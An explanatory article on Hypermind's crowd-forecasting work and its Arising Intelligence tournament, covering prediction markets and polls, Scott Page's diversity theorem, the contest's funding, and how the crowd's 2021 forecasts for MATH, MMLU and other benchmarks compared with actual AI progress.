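# Emile Servan-Schreiber and Hypermind's Arising Intelligence tournament on AI progress

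## Who is Emile Servan-Schreiber, and why does he trust crowds to forecast AI?

Emile Servan-Schreiber is an entrepreneur and researcher who works on collective intelligence, the capacity of a group to judge or predict better than its members do alone. He co-founded Hypermind, a company that combines many people's forecasts into a single crowd forecast for governments, companies and think tanks. In 2021 Hypermind ran two public contests on the progress of artificial intelligence with money from the US funder Open Philanthropy. In the second, Arising Intelligence, participants forecast the state of AI each June from 2022 to 2025. Servan-Schreiber's reasons for expecting a crowd to do this well come from two decades of forecasting politics, business and epidemics, and rest partly on experiments and partly on a piece of algebra.

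According to Hypermind, Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick built their first prediction market, NewsFutures, in Annapolis, Maryland, in the spring of 2000, after reading an article by the economist Robin Hanson. It opened in France, and USA Today's website then carried an American version for sports, with live odds in its articles. The firm became Lumenogic in 2010 and two years later joined the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the University of Pennsylvania psychologist Philip Tetlock. The team won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, largely thanks to people it called superforecasters, generalists whose forecasting record put them in the top two percent of thousands of participants. Lumenogic launched a market called Hypermind in 2014 and later took that name. Servan-Schreiber also wrote *Supercollectif*, a French book on collective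 intelligence, and teaches crowd forecasting at a graduate school in Rabat that Hypermind helped to found.

### Markets and polls

A prediction market produces a forecast from people's bets. A typical share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, as the psychologist Pavel Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. If the price is 60 cents, someone who gives the event a 75% chance expects to gain 15 cents a share and buys, which pushes the price up, while someone who gives it a 40% chance sells. The price at any moment serves as the crowd's probability. People who forecast well earn more money to bet with, so their opinions affect later prices more.

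In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities directly instead of trading, and they can revise them when they like. A formula combines their answers. To reward honesty, the organisers use a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The common choice is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. Over many questions the score also rewards calibration, which means, for example, that about a fifth of the events someone calls 20% likely should happen.

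Economists tended to favour the market. Tetlock told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that the market should always win in theory because no other mechanism gathers a crowd's knowledge as efficiently. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, including Servan-Schreiber and Tetlock, tested the theory in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2016). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market, a poll in which each person worked alone, or a poll in which people worked in teams of up to 15. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers excluded superforecasters from the comparison.

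Market prices beat the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. The team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent answers, gave more weight to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for systematic over- or under-confidence. Atanasov puts their error at 10 to 20 percent below the market's. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions, which is encouraging for forecasting AI, though ten-month seasons are a weak guide to questions that stay open for years. Atanasov also left open whether markets would catch up with large sums at stake and thousands of traders.

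### The case for a crowd

Servan-Schreiber applied this to AI in ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, an interview at the launch of the first contest in early 2021. He argued that sceptics who say AI will never drive a car, create a work or win at Go are always wrong, and that enthusiasts are generally far too optimistic about the dates. He said governments need better forecasts than either group gives, because AI matters to economies and national strategy, and a society can only prepare for changes it sees coming. He presented the contest as a test of whether a crowd could produce credible forecasts for 2023 and 2030.

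Servan-Schreiber said that on complex and unprecedented subjects, any one person's expertise is only relative. Instead of just asking experts, he recommended keeping opinions diverse by encouraging people to think independently, then combining them with an objective method that takes every opinion into account. He added that the most reliable method for forecasts is to organise bets.

The recipe is simpler than the methods in his own research. Five years earlier, Atanasov and colleagues had found that a poll could beat a market if its forecasts were processed well, and the processing that made the difference gives some people's opinions more weight than others'. Hypermind's polling platform, Prescience, goes further by discarding most forecasts before averaging the rest, as his main example shows.

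### Forecasting epidemics with Johns Hopkins

That example was a project with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Several hundred public-health professionals forecast the course of 19 infectious diseases, including Covid-19. Servan-Schreiber said that individually they were generally no more reliable than chance, but that their combined forecast was better than the best individual's.

Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, including Servan-Schreiber and Balick, published the details later that year in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (2021). Between January 2019 and March 2020, 562 volunteers answered at least one of 61 questions, such as how many US states would report high flu activity or which range a case count would fall into. They assigned probabilities to each question's two to six possible answers and could update them at any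 time. Questions stayed open for 47 days on average. Of the volunteers, 54% worked in public health, 15% had another health background, and the rest reported none. Hypermind also invited forecasters who had proved themselves on its own market, and 132 took part.

The Prescience formula gave more weight to people who updated often and had been accurate before, and kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts. It averaged those and then pushed the result further from the middle, because the average of many cautious people comes out too cautious. Sell and colleagues compared each stage with the individuals on 54 of the questions:

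| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Individuals who beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability on every answer | .465 | not reported |
| Average participant | .466 | not reported |
| Simple average of everyone | .331 | 6 |
| Simple average of the latest 30% | .276 | 3 |
| Full formula | .245 | 0 |

Servan-Schreiber's summary holds, but the crowd beat every one of its members only with the full formula. Plain averaging supplied about three fifths of the improvement over the typical participant. The rest came from discarding stale forecasts, sharpening the result, and taking account of forecasters' past accuracy. The crowd was also well calibrated, scoring .0015 on an index where zero is perfect, with the probabilities grouped into bands of five percentage points.

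The results are weaker evidence about experts as such, because the average of .466 includes the 31% of participants with no health background. Seven of the ten best forecasters had a health background, almost exactly the share among all participants. Hypermind's own recruits made up less than a quarter of the participants but took five of the top ten places. A record of good forecasting may have mattered more than a health background, though ten people are too few to show much.

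Sell and colleagues reported two limits of the project that matter for a contest about AI. Forecasters seemed to do better where official data were reliable and frequent, and several questions should have offered higher ranges to choose from. A question about AI four years ahead also doesn't give forecasters the early feedback they can learn from when a disease question closes in seven weeks.

### The diversity theorem

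To explain such results Servan-Schreiber cites what he calls a mathematical law, the diversity theorem of the social scientist Scott Page. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, states it for any group whose members each guess a number and whose collective guess is the average:

*crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses*

The variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and their mean, so it measures how much people disagree. If three people guess 40, 50 and 75 and the true value is 54, their mean is 55, so the crowd misses by 1 and its squared error is 1. Individually they miss by 14, 4 and 21, which gives squared errors of 196, 16 and 441, or 217.67 on average. The guesses lie 15, 5 and 20 away from their mean, which gives a variance of 216.67. The average individual squared error minus the variance is 1, which equals the crowd's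 squared error.

This always holds, and the proof is short. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the truth. When the sum is squared and averaged over everyone, the cross term disappears because differences from a mean add up to zero. That leaves the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error.

Page's example uses seven analysts who predicted the order in which teams would pick the top dozen players in the 2005 American football draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the crowd's squared error was 34.4. The best analyst's was 75. Page adds that a crowd won't always beat its best member. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the theorem guarantees only that a crowd will do no worse than its average member.

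Servan-Schreiber went further, saying that the more experts diverge because a subject is complex, the more likely their combined opinion is to be the most reliable one. He is right in one sense. The crowd's squared error is lower than its average member's by exactly the variance of the members' forecasts, so wider disagreement makes the crowd a better bet than a member picked at random.

It does not make the crowd accurate. If the guess of 75 becomes 105 and the others stay the same, the mean moves to 65 and the crowd misses by 11, so its squared error rises from 1 to 121. The variance almost quadruples, to 816.67, but the average individual error rises even more, to 937.67. Both terms come from the same guesses, so they can't be adjusted independently. More disagreement lowers the crowd's error only if the average individual error rises by less than the variance does. There is no reason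 to count on that for a hard and unfamiliar subject, where people disagree because most of them are badly wrong. If they are mostly wrong in the same direction, averaging does not remove the error they share.

Experiments give the stronger conclusion little support. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) ran three experiments in which people guessed the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The collective estimate beat most individuals each time, but the researchers found no significant correlation between the diversity of the guesses and the crowd's error. The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of guesses, so this finding can't contradict it, though the researchers describe the two as disagreeing. The finding does count against the inference that Servan-Schreiber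 and others draw from the theorem.

### When the forecasters are machines

The ActuIA interviewer also asked whether crowds predict better than AI. Servan-Schreiber said that AI is the best tool when there is plenty of relevant historical data. But when the world changes abruptly, as it did with the pandemic, the old data lose their value, and he said crowds predict better until enough new data exist to retrain the AI.

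That was a fair description of systems that extrapolate from a fixed set of past cases, but AI forecasters now look things up before they answer. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an agent that read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. (He works with Preseen, the company that built it, and a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.) Hypermind now uses AI too. In a 2024 exercise for the OECD, it combined its human forecasters with its own AI system. In 2025 it spun out a company to sell The Forecasting Machine, an online service that gathers current news and applies Servan-Schreiber's idea of pooling many opinions by merging the forecasts of several leading AI models.

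The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares its paid human experts, the Pros, with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten Pros beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the Pros had led by 20 points. Individual Pros still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points, which bears on the diversity argument because the larger crowd of bots did worse than the smaller one.

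The other comparison is more contentious. ForecastBench continually asks for probabilities of future events, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the answers in training. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap between the best models and superforecasters was closing. Good Judgment, which owns the "Superforecaster" trademark and sells superforecasters' predictions, immediately objected. Its *Not So Fast* complains that the human forecasts come from a single engagement in 2024, so the models keep improving while the human results stay fixed. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the newer models and the superforecasters did not answer any of the same questions.

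Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but these objections to ForecastBench are sound. They don't apply to Wilson's result, because people and bots answered the same questions. Hatch makes a different argument against Metaculus, that its Pros are not Superforecasters, whose method depends on trained teams.

Hatch expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, and to have more trouble with geopolitics, policy and emerging technology, where data are sparse. Servan-Schreiber said something close to this in 2021. Servan-Schreiber's broader claim, that AI needs a long and relevant history before it can compete, is hard to defend now that bots forecast about as well as the Pros. Testing his narrower claim, about abrupt change, would require a contest on questions of that kind. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to a match on shared questions,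 and Hatch says none has replied.

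## Who paid for Hypermind's AI forecasts, and what was asked?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for two Hypermind contests in 2021. The first had 26 questions on hardware, research, benchmarks and the economy. The second, Arising Intelligence, had six questions, each covering four successive years, so anyone could check the crowd's forecasts every summer. In 2024 Hypermind also helped the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, estimate the chances of risks and benefits from AI.

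### The contest of early 2021

The first contest ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021 in the United States and France, and anyone could enter for free. The announcement, ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*, recalls the famously wrong prediction made in 1965 by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The questions covered four themes: hardware and supercomputing, research trends, performance on benchmarks, and economic and financial impact. The best forecasters were to share about $7,000, or almost €6,000. According to ActuIA, the forecasts were for 2023, though Servan-Schreiber also mentioned 2030 in his interview.

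Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts under a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to collaborate with Metaculus on a tournament with the same four themes. It classed the work under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* dates the award to March 2021, when the contest had already been open for at least two weeks. The prizes came to less than 6% of the contract's value.

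The Metaculus side was much larger. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes and ran from December 2020 to May 2023. Its organisers wanted to collect a very large number of AI forecasts over different time frames and train models to combine them. Prieto (2023), who reviewed the Metaculus forecasts for Open Philanthropy, counts 111 questions looking ahead from six months to more than six years, and reports that they ran in parallel on Hypermind. The February contest can only have included some of them. Metaculus asked, for example, what the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would be, how many papers researchers would post on AI safety and related subjects, and how well AI would detect objects in photographs.

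Questions like these are easy to settle because the answers come from public lists and databases, but they are a less direct measure of what AI can do. The number of papers on a subject can double without any system becoming more capable, and a company's revenue depends on much besides its technology. Most of the questions in Arising Intelligence were about test scores instead.

### Six questions for Arising Intelligence

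The research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, and Steinhardt chose the questions. Hypermind announced the contest around the end of July 2021. Steinhardt says it started in August, and the first round of forecasting stayed open until the end of September. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post of 18 August 2021 on Steinhardt's blog, Bounded Regret, divides the six questions into two on geopolitics and four on future capabilities.

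Both geopolitical questions were about computing power, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI experiment. One was how much larger or smaller the largest Chinese experiment would be than the largest American one. When the contest opened, the American one was about six times as large. The other was how much computing power the largest experiment by a newcomer would use, with a newcomer defined as any organisation outside China other than OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft.

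Forecasters could start from OpenAI's well-known 2018 estimate that the computing power used in the largest experiments was doubling about every three and a half months. At that pace, it would grow almost elevenfold in a year and more than 13,000-fold in four. Chip prices were falling far too slowly to offset such growth, so most of it had to come from bigger budgets. Forecasters therefore had to judge how long companies could keep multiplying their spending on a single experiment, and whether newcomers could follow them.

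The remaining questions were about the state of the art on four benchmarks. Steinhardt's group had helped create two of them, MATH and MMLU.

**MATH** consists of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, ranging from basic algebra and counting to precalculus. In an easy one, a boy has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can pick. Two yellows make one pair, and choosing two of the four colours makes six more, so the answer is 7.

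A harder problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of *x*² + 2*x* = *i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Adding 1 to both sides gives (*x* + 1)² = 1 + *i*. If the square roots of 1 + *i* are ±(*a* + *bi*), the solutions have real parts −1 + *a* and −1 − *a*, whose product is 1 − *a*². Squaring *a* + *bi* and comparing real parts gives *a*² − *b*² = 1, and comparing absolute values gives *a*² + *b*² = √2. Adding these equations gives *a*² = (1 + √2)/2, so the answer is (1 − √2)/2.

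MATH problems offer no answer choices, so lucky guesses are rare, and a system gets credit only if its final answer is right. The researchers who built MATH gave a sample of the problems to a few people. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. When the contest began, the best AI system had scored 6.9%.

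The meaning of a MATH score depends on which tools are allowed. Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters a similar question in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and one of MATH's creators wanted that question to exclude calculators and computer code. Some competition problems have only about a thousand possible answers, so a short program can try them all. A system that did this would show that it can write the program, which is a different skill from solving the problem.

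**MMLU**, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, tests breadth of knowledge. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, law, medicine and physics, at levels from school to professional examinations. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. The state of the art in mid-2021 was 49.8%, about what a system would score if it knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Its creators estimated that experts would score about 90%, assuming a specialist for each subject.

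**Something Something v2** tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. It contains about 220,000 clips of people doing simple things with everyday objects, and the system must pick the right description from 174 templates, such as "pushing something from left to right". The name comes from the templates' use of "something" in place of the object. The system has to follow the movement, because recognising a cup in one frame does little to show which way it is moving or whether the person is only pretending to pick it up.

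**CIFAR-10** is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. By 2021, AI systems scored above 99% on the ordinary version. The contest used a much harder version in which an attacker alters each picture to fool the system. In the standard test, the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice. The score is the share of pictures the system still classifies correctly. Researchers can test only against attacks they know of, so a better attack can lower an old score, which can't happen on the other three benchmarks.

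Steinhardt counts resistance to such attacks as a safety property, so CIFAR-10 is the only safety benchmark of the four. The other three measure what AI can do when nobody is trying to trick it. Including both kinds meant Steinhardt could compare progress in capability with progress in safety, though one benchmark of small pictures is a narrow basis for judging safety.

### Resolution and prizes

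Each question had four versions, which resolved on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. For a benchmark, the answer was the highest score that anyone had credibly claimed for an AI system by that date. Forecasters therefore had to predict what researchers would publish as well as what their systems could do. A new model that nobody had tested on MATH, for example, didn't count, however good it was at mathematics.

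Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each version, showing how likely they thought each range of scores was. Anyone who answered everything submitted 24 distributions. Hypermind's entry form limited how wide these could be. Forecasters could revise their forecasts for later years as results came in. Hypermind accepted forecasts for the June 2023 questions until 14 August 2022. "Arising Intelligence 2022", a name participants also use, was the first year of the same tournament and had its own ranking of 146 forecasters.

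Prizes totalled $30,000, or $5,000 for each of the six questions. They rose from $3,000 for 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for 2025 forecasts. The larger prizes were for the hardest forecasts, but forecasters had to wait almost four years to win them. Each benchmark attracted 60 to 70 people. Steinhardt calculated that the average payout per person was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's version.

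Steinhardt described the payments as close to a proper scoring rule, so forecasters had a reason to report what they believed. They had less reason to explain their forecasts, because the pool of money was fixed and sharing a good argument helped rivals take a larger share. One contestant complained that the question pages had very little discussion. Servan-Schreiber might not mind, since he wants members of a crowd to think independently. But a government that wants to prepare for AI would learn more from a forecast that came with reasons, especially if the forecast was surprising.

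The same contestant thought the questions mainly tested skill at extending trends and drawing distributions around them. He suggested having people who expect advanced AI soon debate people who don't, then writing questions about the points where they disagree most. His criticism of the benchmark questions is fair if the aim is to settle arguments about the future of AI, but test scores give every forecaster the same clear target, and deep disagreements are often hard to turn into questions with definite answers.

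### The second contract

Steinhardt says that Open Philanthropy funded the Arising Intelligence forecasts, and guesses that it paid Hypermind directly instead of making a grant to Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a contract that fits this account, awarded in March 2021 for $147,180 to support forecasts on AI development. The match is an inference, because the description doesn't mention Steinhardt or the tournament.

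The inference is fairly strong, because the contract is dated a few months before the launch and the other AI contract that Open Philanthropy gave Hypermind that month was for the collaboration with Metaculus. A further contract, for $72,000, was for forecasting Covid-19. If the inference is right, prizes made up about a fifth of the cost of Arising Intelligence, compared with less than 6% for the earlier contest, and the two contests together cost Open Philanthropy $268,304.

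The funder may also have influenced who did the forecasting. Steinhardt guesses that the main effect of Open Philanthropy's involvement was that the work went to Hypermind rather than Good Judgment. Judging the tournament therefore partly means judging the crowd that Hypermind recruited.

### Risks and benefits for the OECD

The OECD's exercise covered the effects of AI on society up to 2030. It began with the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, chaired by Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. According to the OECD's summary of a June 2024 meeting, the group had grown to more than 65 members in its first year. It had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and was choosing the ten most important of each. The benefits in the OECD report that followed include faster scientific progress and higher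 productivity, and the risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation, concentration of power and accidents in critical systems.

Rafał Kierzenkowski, the OECD's senior counsellor for strategic foresight, told the June meeting that members would receive an invitation in July to forecast such developments. The plan was to compare their probabilities with those of Hypermind forecasters who had good track records but were not necessarily AI experts. Kierzenkowski's team had never used the method and wanted to find out whether it could help governments and how much the experts disagreed with one another.

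The group's members disagreed a good deal about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Several wanted the group to study what governments should do if it arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and some doubted that the idea was coherent. Asking each member for probabilities shows how wide such a split is, whereas a report written by consensus tends to hide it.

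The comparison with Hypermind's crowd is harder to interpret. If the experts thought a risk more likely than the crowd did, they might know more about it, or they might be too worried about a danger they had spent a year discussing. The experts had also drawn up the list of risks themselves. Only the outcomes can show which group forecast better, and for questions about 2030 that means a long wait. A benchmark produces a score, but judging "concentration of power" requires an agreed measure, such as a few companies' share of the world's computing power, and a poor measure would make the forecast less useful.

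On 15 and 16 October 2024, senior officials in the OECD's Global Strategy Group met under Canada and Greece to discuss "Futures of Global AI Governance". The meeting was built around a set of scenarios, and business, trade unions and countries outside the OECD took part in the first half (OECD, 2024). The expert group's scenarios were a key input (OECD, 2025). Scenarios help officials think through what they would do in a possible future, but officials also need to know how likely that future is. For that they need probabilities like those Kierzenkowski's team asked the experts and Hypermind to supply.

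## What did the Arising Intelligence crowd predict, and what happened?

The last Arising Intelligence questions came due on 30 June 2025, so the crowd's forecasts can now be compared with events, while the OECD's must wait until 2030. In 2021 the crowd expected AI to improve quickly at mathematics, but AI improved several times faster than predicted. The crowd also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, two years in a row. Its forecasts for video recognition and resistance to attack were closer, at least in the first year.

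The table compares the crowd's central forecasts from 2021, and its revised July 2022 medians for June 2023, with the best scores that met the rules. A cell is empty where there is no reliable figure.

| Benchmark | June | Crowd forecast in 2021 | Crowd median in July 2022 | Best eligible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2022 | 12.7% | | 50.3% |
| MATH | 2023 | 21% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MATH | 2024 | 31% | | |
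| MATH | 2025 | 52% | | |
| MMLU | 2022 | 57.1% | | 67.5% |
| MMLU | 2023 | | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 2022 | 70.4% | | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | 2022 | 73.0% | | 75.3% |

### June 2022: two results in the far tail

The crowd expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it rose to 50.3%. The crowd expected the best MMLU score to rise from 49.8% to 57.1%, but it rose to 67.5%. DeepMind's Gopher model had already passed the MMLU forecast in December 2021, a little over two months after the first round of forecasting closed, with a score of 60.0%. DeepMind's Chinchilla model reached 67.5% the following March.

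The contest asked for whole probability distributions because a forecast can be some distance from the result and still be good, if the forecaster expressed uncertainty. Drawn as a curve, a distribution is high around the scores the crowd thought likely and falls towards zero in the tails on either side. The 90% credible interval is the middle part that holds 90% of the probability, with 5% below it and 5% above. If the crowd is well calibrated, about one result in ten should fall outside this interval.

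In the first year, two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges, and Steinhardt described both as being in the far tails. If the four results were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would have at least two such misses only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.052). They were not quite independent, since better language models raise both scores, so the two misses are somewhat weaker evidence of poor calibration. But the calculation also doesn't account for the size of a miss, and the MATH result was almost 38 points above the central forecast.

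The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, and Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The record was about 7% the day before. If the question had resolved then, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high, and the first round would have suggested that progress in mathematics was slower than expected.

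The size of the first-year error therefore depends heavily on one date. But the crowd would have underestimated progress even if Minerva had missed the first deadline, because its score would then have counted in June 2023, and in 2021 the crowd had expected only 21% by that date. It had not expected AI to get half the problems right until 2025.

The other two results were also near the edges of the crowd's distributions, but the crowd had given scores in those ranges a reasonable probability. Video recognition finished 2.3 points above the forecast. Accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures finished 3.8 points below its forecast, the only one of the four results to fall short. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving quickly and its safety properties slowly. The contrast with MATH and MMLU is striking, but missing a forecast by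 3.8 points on one set of small pictures is weak evidence for a general claim about safety.

### June 2023: a good forecast and a bad one

After Minerva, the crowd raised its median MATH forecast for June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%. The result was 69.6%. Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that this was within the crowd's range. The score came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write its solutions in steps. The system attempted each problem many times, and its most common answer was its final one.

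The same paper described a better way of choosing among the attempts, which scored about 10 points higher. The contest's rules excluded that result because the system had trained on some of MATH's test problems, the only training data the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the crowd's median would have been about 15 points too low instead of 5.5.

The MMLU forecast was much worse, and the crowd had a public warning. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a post of July 2022, Steinhardt noted that Hypermind's median for the following June was only 72.5%, and wrote that this "intuitively seems too low to me". His reason was a short calculation. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects it scored only 54.9%, while Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a system with Minerva's skill in them and Chinchilla's in the rest would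 gain

*(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points*

and score 74.2%. That was already above the crowd's median for a year later, and it required only that somebody combine two existing achievements. Steinhardt put the chance of this happening within the year at about 65%.

Hypermind accepted forecasts for another four weeks after the warning, but if the crowd's forecast moved in that time, it did not move far enough. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% in the autumn, and GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, almost 14 points above the July median and far outside the crowd's final distribution. GPT-4 was clearly eligible. Hypermind's rules, which Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* quotes, barred systems trained specifically on MMLU data, and GPT-4 got its score with just five worked examples in each prompt.

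The second-year forecasts therefore suggest that the crowd learned unevenly. It tripled its MATH forecast after a single model overturned its expectations. After a similar but smaller surprise on MMLU, it expected the record to rise by only 5 points in the next year, even though it had risen by almost 18 in the previous year.

### June 2024 and June 2025

Steinhardt publicly reviewed the first two rounds, but his posts on LessWrong, where he writes as jsteinhardt, include no review of the third or fourth. Metaculus had copied the MATH and MMLU questions and meant to resolve them the same way as Hypermind. But Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) were both still unresolved in autumn 2025, months after the final date.

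Published scores still set a minimum for the outcomes on MATH and MMLU, because the best score to date cannot fall. For June 2024, the MATH answer must be at least 76.6%, the score without code that OpenAI reported when it announced GPT-4o that May. This is about two and a half times the 31% that the crowd forecast in 2021. Google's report on Gemini 1.5, from the same month, gave even higher scores without tools for a version specialised in mathematics.

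The crowd's 2021 forecast for the best MATH score in June 2025 was higher, at 52%, but so were the actual scores. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024, and Barnett's separate Metaculus question on the best score before 2025 resolved at 94.8%. If the contest's organisers accepted the same result, the crowd's forecast was at least 42 points too low. On MMLU, the best models had passed 90% by early 2025, roughly the level that the benchmark's creators estimated for experts.

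The crowd's 52% forecast seemed too high when it was made. Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that he was not sure the top end of his range would have reached 50%. He said he would be pretty impressed by a system that got more than half the problems right, and super-impressed by one that got 80%. The crowd's trend pointed to 80% by about 2028, which struck him as wild. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, so he raised his expectations for the next four years of AI progress.

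He was right to move in the crowd's direction. But the crowd's range for 2025 was only about 40% to 60%, perhaps because Hypermind's entry form limited how wide a distribution could be. Although the forecast was bold for 2021, it assigned almost no probability to the actual result.

A forum comment from 2025 makes the gap look larger still by comparing the crowd's 52% with a score of 97.3% on MATH-500. The commenter wrongly describes MATH-500 as a selection of only the hardest problems, made because AI had outgrown the full benchmark. MATH-500 comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind the June 2023 result. Lightman and colleagues wanted more training data, so they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training set and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for testing. The 500 include easy problems as well as hard ones. The researchers made this split in 2023,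 when the best systems still failed on a large share of MATH.

The comparison is still fair, because a score of 97.3% on 500 randomly chosen problems should be within about 1.5 points of the score on the full test. Steinhardt had also accepted an earlier result on the same 500 problems, Lightman and colleagues' 69.6%.

### Do calculators count?

In August 2023, shortly after the second round, a paper reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH using Code Interpreter, a tool for writing and running programs. That was almost 15 points above the June record. Readers commenting on Steinhardt's second review argued about whether such a result should count in later rounds.

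One of MATH's creators said it should not. Many competitions like those MATH draws on forbid calculators, and the people whose scores serve as the human comparison worked without them. Code also lets a system try every possible answer to some problems. He had no objection to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

Others replied that the text of the Metaculus question did not rule out tools. One added that the line between a model and a calculator program is artificial, because both run on the same hardware and a neural network could in theory contain a calculator. The response was that a "no calculators" rule in an exam forbids a particular tool but still allows mental arithmetic, and that it is easy enough to tell whether a model has used such a tool.

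The creator has the better case about what makes MATH informative, since a ban on tools keeps AI scores comparable with one another and with human scores. But people had put effort into a contest with prize money, and they could rely only on the rules they were given. Those rules let a system use "scratch space" before answering, did not mention calculators, and left unclear cases to Steinhardt's judgement. The restriction the creator had in mind was in a comment under a different question, Barnett's.

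Steinhardt seems to have assumed in 2022 that tools were allowed. He listed calculators among the ways the MATH record might rise by June 2023, and he gave a roughly 50% chance that somebody would try one if at least one industry laboratory published a paper focused on mathematics that year. He estimated that calculation slips caused about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors, or around 15 points.

The dispute matters for the June 2024 question only if the best score with code was higher than the best score without it, in which case it could affect who deserved the prizes. Either way, the crowd's 2021 forecast of 31% was far too low. By 2025 the best systems scored about 95% without code.

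### The two questions about computing power

Steinhardt left the two geopolitical questions out of his first review, so the crowd's record on them is much less clear. On the first, the crowd expected China to overturn the sixfold American lead of 2021 and have the larger experiment by 2025. One contestant disagreed and expected the United States to stay ahead by a smaller margin.

The limited evidence favours the contestant, at least on who would be ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14 to 1 in Colossus 2's favour.

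The estimate is not conclusive, because it came more than a year after the final resolution date and compares data centres, whereas the contest question was about single experiments. A company can make up for smaller data centres by running an experiment for longer or spreading it over several sites. Still, if Horinger is among China's largest data centres, a gap this large would be very surprising had China moved ahead by mid-2025. The crowd's forecast was probably wrong, and if the American lead grew, it was also wrong about the direction of change.

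The second question asked how much computing power the largest experiment by a newcomer would use. The crowd expected growth to stay close to OpenAI's 2018 estimate of a doubling about every three and a half months. There was already reason to doubt that pace, because an updated analysis of 45 AI systems from 2012 to mid-2021, reported in *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, found a doubling time of 6.2 months.

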